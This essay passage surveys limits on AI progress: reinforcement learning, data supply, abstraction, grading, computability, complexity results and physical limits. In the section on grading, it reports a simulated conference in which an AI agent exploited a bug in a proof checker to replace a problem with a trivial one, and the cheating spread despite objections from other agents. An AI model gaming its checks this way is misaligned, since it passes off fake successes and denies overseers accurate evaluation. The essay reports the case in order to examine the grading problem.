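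*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an apparently fixed limit may be a lack of practice. Its models played a game in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best choice is to switch to the hammer. The researchers varied how often this switch appeared in the text the models first learned from. When it made up at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and the models used the hammer even less than before. But with four to eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 rate learned it. The researchers could predict success from the number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt would switch and win. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch.

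These results show that it matters less than it seems whether training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more likely to succeed. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a base model gets each right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, which is effectively never. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that random typing would eventually produce any solution. But the shorter problems are essential. Qu (2026) found in *Primitives and Paths* that models that could carry out every step reliably sometimes failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution for training to reward.

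A teacher can supply correct solutions that a model fails to find by itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues repeatedly gave models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of their ability before further practice. The share of problems the models could solve in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A system already better than any teacher would have to rely on partial credit and easier problems instead.

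Nearly all these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows that training on human text did not confine its model to what people had already proved. The disproof does not settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, since the base model might also have found it given an enormous number of attempts. The sceptics' doubts concern generalisation, and even if they are right, turning a rare success into a reliable one is a large gain in precision.

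### The supply of data

Genewein and colleagues list several obstacles that could slow AI progress beyond the human level. One is a shortage of data, because models are growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on. By some estimates, developers will run out of such text within the decade.

Models can generate more training text themselves, but training on it carelessly makes them worse, partly because rare information disappears. If one document in a thousand mentions some fact, a sample of a thousand documents will leave it out 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the fact, and neither can a later model trained only on the first model's output.

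The proposed remedy for the shortage of human data resembles AlphaGo Zero's training. A model uses extra computation to improve its answers, by searching or checking, and the next model learns from the improved versions. Developers can also use simulations, or let systems learn from the results of their own actions. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model without human demonstrations of reasoning, although the model had first learned from ordinary text. Genewein and colleagues expect the shortage to slow progress at most, if data from such sources can grow along with computing power.

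That seems right for skills such as proving theorems, where extra computation can produce correct examples that nobody has written. It is less convincing for facts about the world. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday with more computation, and a simulated patient will respond to a new drug only as the simulation's designers assumed. Learning such facts requires new observations.

### Inherited concepts

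Genewein and colleagues call the second obstacle the abstraction barrier. Alexander Lerchner, one of the group, suggests that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Current models never had to discover the concept of force, for example, because people had already put it into words. Lerchner thinks computation alone cannot connect symbols to physical reality, and that this takes a being with experiences. This reason goes further than Lawrence's point that fast communication removes the pressure to form abstractions.

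Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity. *If Anyone Builds It* draws the opposite conclusion from Brahe's journal, and nobody has run either experiment at full scale. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because no single person got from Brahe to relativity either. It took three centuries, many new observations and the invention of calculus.

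Their direct remedy is to have systems learn from sensors and test ideas by acting on the world. Experiments take time, so such a system could improve only as fast as its experiments allowed. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AI systems might surpass people even if each system were limited to human concepts.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so any concepts it has did not come from human play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of these concepts and teach them to people.

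Researchers looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero by finding patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the plans it chose from weaker ones it had considered. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and if it had more in common with AlphaZero's games than with human ones. They then found chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept. Four grandmasters chose moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts.

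| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before studying | Matched it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the idea clever.

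Overall, the grandmasters improved from 25% to 46%, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The sample was small, the second set of positions may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's analysis. The players may also simply have learned to expect strange moves. Many of the ideas were new combinations of familiar ones, used where they go against human principles.

The experiment shows that a machine can develop useful ideas without human examples, and it suggests that people can learn some of them. It is weaker evidence about the abstraction barrier in science, because AlphaZero received the board as squares and pieces and never had to decide what the basic objects were. A system studying raw measurements would have to decide this first.

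### Grading work that people cannot judge

AlphaZero also didn't need a judge better than itself, because the rules of chess determine who wins. Genewein and colleagues' third obstacle is that nobody knows how to grade general reasoning beyond the human level quickly and reliably. Without reliable grading, training could stall or could reward answers that only look good to the grader.

People can often judge work they could not have produced. For example, anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A large group of poor judges can also be reliable, but only if they make different mistakes, as with repeated attempts at a step. Human judgement therefore limits a system most where people make the same mistakes.

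Automatic graders have flaws too. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. The researchers who ran the simulation think the objectors could have contained it if they had been able to punish the cheats. Punishment might work against tricks that other agents can recognise, but it would not help with a mistake that every agent believes to be correct.

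Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to create harder tests. AI systems could set problems for one another or compete directly, which needs no human judge but measures only how good they are at that contest. Developers could also judge systems by open-ended results that people care about, such as scientific progress, but this feedback is slow and rare. A system that makes weekly forecasts gets 520 results in ten years, while one that advises on ten-year plans gets one result per plan. Until that result arrives, people can judge the advice only by whether the reasoning convinces them.

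## Limits set by logic, computational cost and physics

No procedure can answer certain questions, and others would take longer to answer than the universe has existed. Neither brains nor machines can answer them, even with better data and graders. Some of these limits are theorems, but others were only conjectures, several of which AI overturned in 2026.

### Questions that no program can answer

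A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt on that input.

Suppose a program called Predictor could correctly determine whether any program halts on any given input. Someone could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Predictor to check whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. If Predictor outputs yes, Contrary runs forever. If it outputs no, Contrary halts. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Predictor predicts, so Predictor cannot exist. The same obstacle prevents any computer from running AIXI.

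Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem in 1931. If a set of axioms is free of contradictions, strong enough for basic arithmetic, and specified precisely enough for a program to check proofs, some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from it.

This follows from the unsolvability of the halting problem, if we assume that the axioms prove only true statements. Suppose they could prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts". A computer could then decide whether any given program halts by alternately running it for one more step and checking the next possible proof. Eventually, either the program would halt or a proof that it never halts would turn up. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so some programs run forever even though the axioms cannot prove that they do.

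Such programs can be small. Researchers study them using Turing machines, simple imaginary computers whose size is their number of internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines halt, and checked the proof by computer. People have also built a machine with fewer than 750 states that halts only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict one another. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but no one can prove this from those axioms.

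Most useful programs are different, because programmers write them to finish and usually know why they will. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as Claude's proofs, described earlier, that 239 test programs always finish.

### Do people escape Gödel's theorem?

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989, that human mathematical insight is not mechanical. If they are right, no designed system could fully match it. Their argument relies on Gödel's theorem, which provides, for any suitable set of axioms, a statement that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this statement". The axioms can't prove the statement, but Lucas and Penrose argued that people can see it is true.

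But people can see that the statement is true only if they know that the axioms are consistent. A machine given this as an extra assumption can draw the same conclusion. To outdo a machine that reproduced all their reasoning, people would have to know that this reasoning was consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, describe this as a core objection to the argument, since people cannot be certain that they reason soundly. Even experts have been wrong about whether their axioms were consistent. In 1902 Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of his foundations of arithmetic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

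### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a more limited result, that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once under their strict definitions of those terms.

| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accurate | The system may say "don't know", but every answer it gives is correct. If its answers involve chance, every answer it could possibly give must be correct. |
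| Trusted | Some group of people assume that the system is accurate. |
| Human-level | Whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it. |

The proof resembles Turing's. In its simplest version, Panigrahy and Sharan take a system, A, that always eventually replies, and write a program that asks A whether the program itself will stop. The program runs forever if A answers that it will stop, and stops after any other reply.

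| A's reply | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "It will stop" | Runs forever | A is wrong |
| "It will not stop" | Stops | A is wrong |
| "Don't know" | Stops | A has made no mistake |

If A is accurate, it must reply "don't know", and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to conclude that the program stops, and so solve a problem that A cannot.

The argument depends heavily on the word "trusted". Without trust, a person can prove only that the program stops *if* A is accurate, and A could prove that too. By also assuming that A is accurate, the person can conclude that the program stops. A cannot safely make that assumption, because it would then answer that the program will stop, and be wrong. Under the definitions, the person's solution counts as proved even though it rests on this assumption, and trust can come from testing alone. If someone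 trusts A because it has been right a million times, their conclusion is no more certain than the evidence from that record.

People have the same weakness. Suppose someone asks Ann, "Will you answer no to this question?" If she says yes, she is wrong because she did not answer no, and if she says no, she is wrong because she did. She has to stay silent to avoid being wrong, and Bob, who knows that she is careful, can correctly say that she will not answer no. A second AI system that trusted A could do what Bob does. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly point out that improving A does not remove the weakness, because anyone can write a new program that consults the improved version. This shows that each reasoner has questions about itself that it cannot answer correctly. It does not show that people reason better, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people are superior overall.

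They also prove that the problem remains even if some error is allowed. If any probability a system gives must be within 25 percentage points of the truth, there is still a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but about which the system must always abstain.

In another version, which concerns time, a program queries A about whether the program will still be running after a trillion steps. It stops as soon as A answers yes and otherwise keeps running. If A answers yes early, the program stops and A is wrong. To avoid this error, A must abstain or spend nearly a trillion steps on the question. Yet someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running.

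In all these examples, the problem includes the system trying to solve it. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that this could happen in practice once many programs consult the same general-purpose AI. For instance, a company might ask a model how its purchasing software will react to a price change, when that software asks the same model what to buy. But the answer to a question about proteins or prime numbers does not depend on what the system says, so this theorem does not limit how well a system can answer it.

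### Problems that take too long

Other questions have answers that a computer could find, but only with an impractical amount of work. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Calculating its length takes only 24,978 additions, but the number of possible round trips has about 99,000 digits, so nobody could check them one by one for a shorter trip. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that researchers proved in May 2004 that no shorter trip existed, using computation that would have taken a single machine about 85 years.

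Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem easy if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of these problems. NP is the class of problems for which a yes answer comes with evidence that a computer can check that quickly. "Is there a round trip of under 900,000 units?" is in NP, because a short enough route proves that the answer is yes. Nobody has proved that NP contains any problem outside P, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), most researchers suspect that it does.

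Some problems in NP are NP-complete, which means that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The round-trip problem and 3SAT are both NP-complete. A 3SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away", each involving three yes-or-no variables. The solver must determine whether any set of choices satisfies every condition.

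This makes exact reasoning about probabilities intractable in the worst case. Suppose 50 guests each toss a coin to decide whether to come to a party. The probability that all the conditions hold is the number of combinations that satisfy them, divided by 2⁵⁰. Anyone who could always calculate such probabilities quickly could therefore solve 3SAT quickly, by checking whether the answer was above zero. An approximate answer guaranteed to be right within a factor of two would also be enough. Unless P equals NP, no reasoner can make these calculations quickly in every case.

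Faster hardware helps very little with the worst cases. Before 2026 the best guaranteed method for 3SAT took about 1.31ⁿ steps for *n* variables, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about 26 more variables. In 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated that physics limits a one-kilogram computer to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A computer running at that speed since the Big Bang would still not have tried every combination of values for 230 yes-or-no variables.

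### Why typical cases can be easier

But these are worst cases. A 3SAT problem with few conditions per variable is usually easy, because almost any sensible set of choices works. One with many conditions per variable usually contains a contradiction that is fairly easy to find. Randomly generated problems are hardest in between, at about 4.3 conditions per variable. Problems from industry tend to have structure that programs can exploit, so engineers checking chip designs routinely solve some with over a million variables. Researchers are still studying how often hard problems are hard in practice, according to Quanta Magazine.

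Nearly perfect answers can also take much less computation than perfect ones. By June 2003 the researchers knew that Helsgaun's route was within 0.01% of the shortest possible length, and they spent most of the following year proving that no route was shorter. A delivery company would not have waited for that proof, because its planners lose very little precision by giving up the guarantee of a perfect answer.

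*Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, makes a broader version of this point. If P equalled NP, computers could quickly find any solution they can quickly check. That would be enormously useful, but it would also break the codes that protect information online. The post argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits while leaving the codes unbroken. Codes are a special case because their designers choose problems that are hard nearly every time.

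### What a transformer can do in one pass

Transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, are also limited by the fixed number of layers they pass text through before choosing each new token. Each layer does many calculations at once, but the layers run one after another. A network with 100 layers therefore does about 100 rounds of calculation per token, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

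In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if it answers without writing out any steps. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of reasonable size can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. Most researchers believe that tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles is outside this class.

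In practice, that limit is far away. Any two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle, so a network can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds. Even if each round needed four layers, 100 layers would be enough for over 30 million shuffles. Working out what an arbitrary program will do is harder, because each step may depend on the one before, with no known way to shorten the sequence.

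Writing out steps removes the fixed limit on depth. A model can read back each token it writes and pass it through all its layers again, so a 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can use up to a million layers in sequence. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the length of the question, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Writing out steps does not make NP-complete problems easy, however. If a problem takes exponentially many steps, the model has to write an exponentially long text.

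These theorems show that some transformer could compute a given function, but not that training will produce that transformer. In theory, a fixed-depth transformer can add up a long list of numbers in one pass, so DeepSeek-V3's trouble with four additions did not come from a limit of its design.

### Conjectures that fell in 2026

Turing proved his theorem, so it will not be overturned. Most limits on how much computation a problem requires had much weaker support. Researchers believed in them mainly because decades of searching had produced no faster methods.

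The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The textbook method for finding the shortest distance between every pair of *n* places on a map takes about *n*³. Under two standard hypotheses, no method could lower either exponent, and researchers used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it.

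Multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, produces a third matrix in which each entry combines a row of the first with a column of the second. Known fast methods calculate every entry, even when only some are wanted. Claude's algorithm starts from a method published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other methods and failed. Earlier proofs had shown how to turn 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems into the problem of calculating only the wanted entries. Researchers had taken these proofs as evidence that this problem was hard, but combined with Claude's algorithm, the proofs now provide faster ways to solve the others.

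People then improved on the AI's explanation. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presents a different method for 3SUM that takes only about five pages to explain. The method also refutes the corresponding hypotheses for sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms.

On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. It held that the time needed for 3SAT grows exponentially, as 2 to the power ε*n* for some fixed ε above zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

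2 to the power *c* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), where *c* is a constant.

The factor that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed ε works, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and *c* = 1, it falls to one half only when *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

The real constants are much worse. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier methods only at about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. Improvements reduce this to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion, but Majdoddin calculates that no algorithm of the same general design can beat the earlier methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is still too large a problem for any physical object to store.

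Brunner and colleagues show that most results based on the exponential time hypothesis survive its refutation, with slightly smaller exponents, if researchers instead assume a weaker hypothesis from 1990. But the refutation shows that decades of failure to beat an exact limit are weak evidence for it. Some experts had said so, including Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. He says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he felt vindicated.

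### Limits that AI proved

AI also turned some conjectured limits into theorems. The determinant of a matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger matrices follow a similar pattern, and for a 13-by-13 matrix each expression has more than six billion terms (NDTV, *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*). A standard shortcut gives the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture.

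The permanent matters for reasoning because it counts possibilities. If a matrix has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 everywhere else, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Calculating exact probabilities often requires this kind of counting. However, the theorem covers only methods that use only addition and multiplication. Ordinary programs can also compare numbers or use their digits, so the theorem does not settle whether P equals NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

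Matrix multiplication is the only one of these problems for which AI found both a faster method and a proof that the exponent can't be lowered further. The usual method takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, that is about 1.07 billion multiplications, while a method Volker Strassen found in 1969 needs about 282 million (Xataka, *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*). Strassen's method lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.37. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026. In November it proved that any exact method needs at least ½ × *n*^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted.

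The proof uses an unrelated task, checking several lists for repeated items. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that a matrix multiplication exponent below 9/4 would allow many networks for this task to be compressed into one, which would break a known limit on how small such networks can be. Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove the exponent is above 2, the obvious minimum, since the result has *n*² entries to fill in.

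Ignoring constant factors, the new exponents are worth this much:

| Problem | Exponent before 2026 | Exponent now | Saving at *n* = 1,000 | Saving at *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Shortest paths | 3 | 2.9995 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Matrix multiplication | 2.371 | 2.25 | 2.3 times fewer steps | 5.3 times fewer steps |

Halving the work in 3SUM would require an input of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers. Constant factors probably cancel out the saving in matrix multiplication at realistic sizes, although it looks more useful than the 3SUM saving. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi quotes a comment that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. The lower bound means the exponent cannot fall to 2, although many researchers had expected it to. An exponent of 2 would have saved a further factor of about 6 at *n* = 1,000 and 32 at a million.

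The bound leaves some room for improvement at ordinary matrix sizes. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the minimum is about 3 million multiplications, almost a hundred times fewer than Strassen's method uses, although nobody knows how to get near it. The bound also applies only to exact results, so it does not strictly limit language models, which spend most of their computation multiplying matrices but tolerate rounding and other approximations.

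### Energy

Computation also takes energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

*kT* ln 2

joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, which would be enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits every second.

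Nvidia's B200, a common AI chip, uses about 1,000 watts to do roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation uses about 170 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. An operation erases many bits, perhaps a thousand, which would still put the chip about 170,000 times above the limit. The brain is closer to the limit. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common rough estimate, it uses about 25 times less energy per operation than the chip. On Lawrence's figure of 10¹⁸, it uses 25,000 times less.

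Chip designers will meet other limits before Landauer's bound. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chip technology could become only about 200 times more energy-efficient than it was then. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If energy efficiency improved at the same rate, it would reach the 200-fold limit in 13 years and Landauer's bound in about 30. Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do any calculation without erasing anything. Nobody has built a practical machine that works this way.

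A designed system can also use more power than a brain. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much as 50 million brains. Money may therefore become a limit before energy efficiency does. According to Genewein and colleagues, investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Starting from $100 billion a year, spending that grew at that rate would exceed the world's annual economic output within eight years. Progress would continue after spending levelled off, because better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given AI task by at least 75% a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

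### Distance and time

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. A chip that runs at 3 billion cycles a second can therefore send a signal at most 10 centimetres per cycle, and designers already have to allow for this limit. The fastest nerve signals travel at only about 120 metres a second and need more than a millisecond to cross the brain. Light travels about 375 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a small country could coordinate its parts as quickly as a brain does, but one that thought a million times faster than a person would have to be much smaller to stay coordinated.

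Experiments impose a stricter limit, because quicker thinking does not make cells grow or patients recover any faster. Suppose a research project takes ten years, three spent thinking and seven waiting for results. By the logic of Amdahl's law, a reasoner that thought infinitely fast would still take seven years, so the project would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

A better reasoner could also shorten the waiting by choosing more informative experiments or running several at once. In the earlier example of finding where a set of numbers begins, seven well-chosen questions replaced hundreds of random ones. If good choices cut seven years of experiments to two, the project would go five times as fast. But finding out whether a drug is safe after two years of use still takes two years, unless researchers can tell from existing data or a reliable simulation.

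### Which limits matter first

The time experiments take already limits research and will matter more as thinking gets faster. Exponential growth in computation also matters already, but mainly when someone needs a guaranteed answer to a hard problem. Money and the efficiency of conventional chips could slow progress within ten or fifteen years. Landauer's bound is further off, and the theorems of Turing and Gödel rarely affect questions people have a practical reason to ask.

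None of these limits lies at the human level. The logical and computational ones apply equally to people, who reach them sooner because they think more slowly and hold less in mind. People have an advantage in energy per operation, but a data centre can make up for that by using more electricity. A faster reasoner, however, has to wait just as long as a slower one for the result of an experiment.
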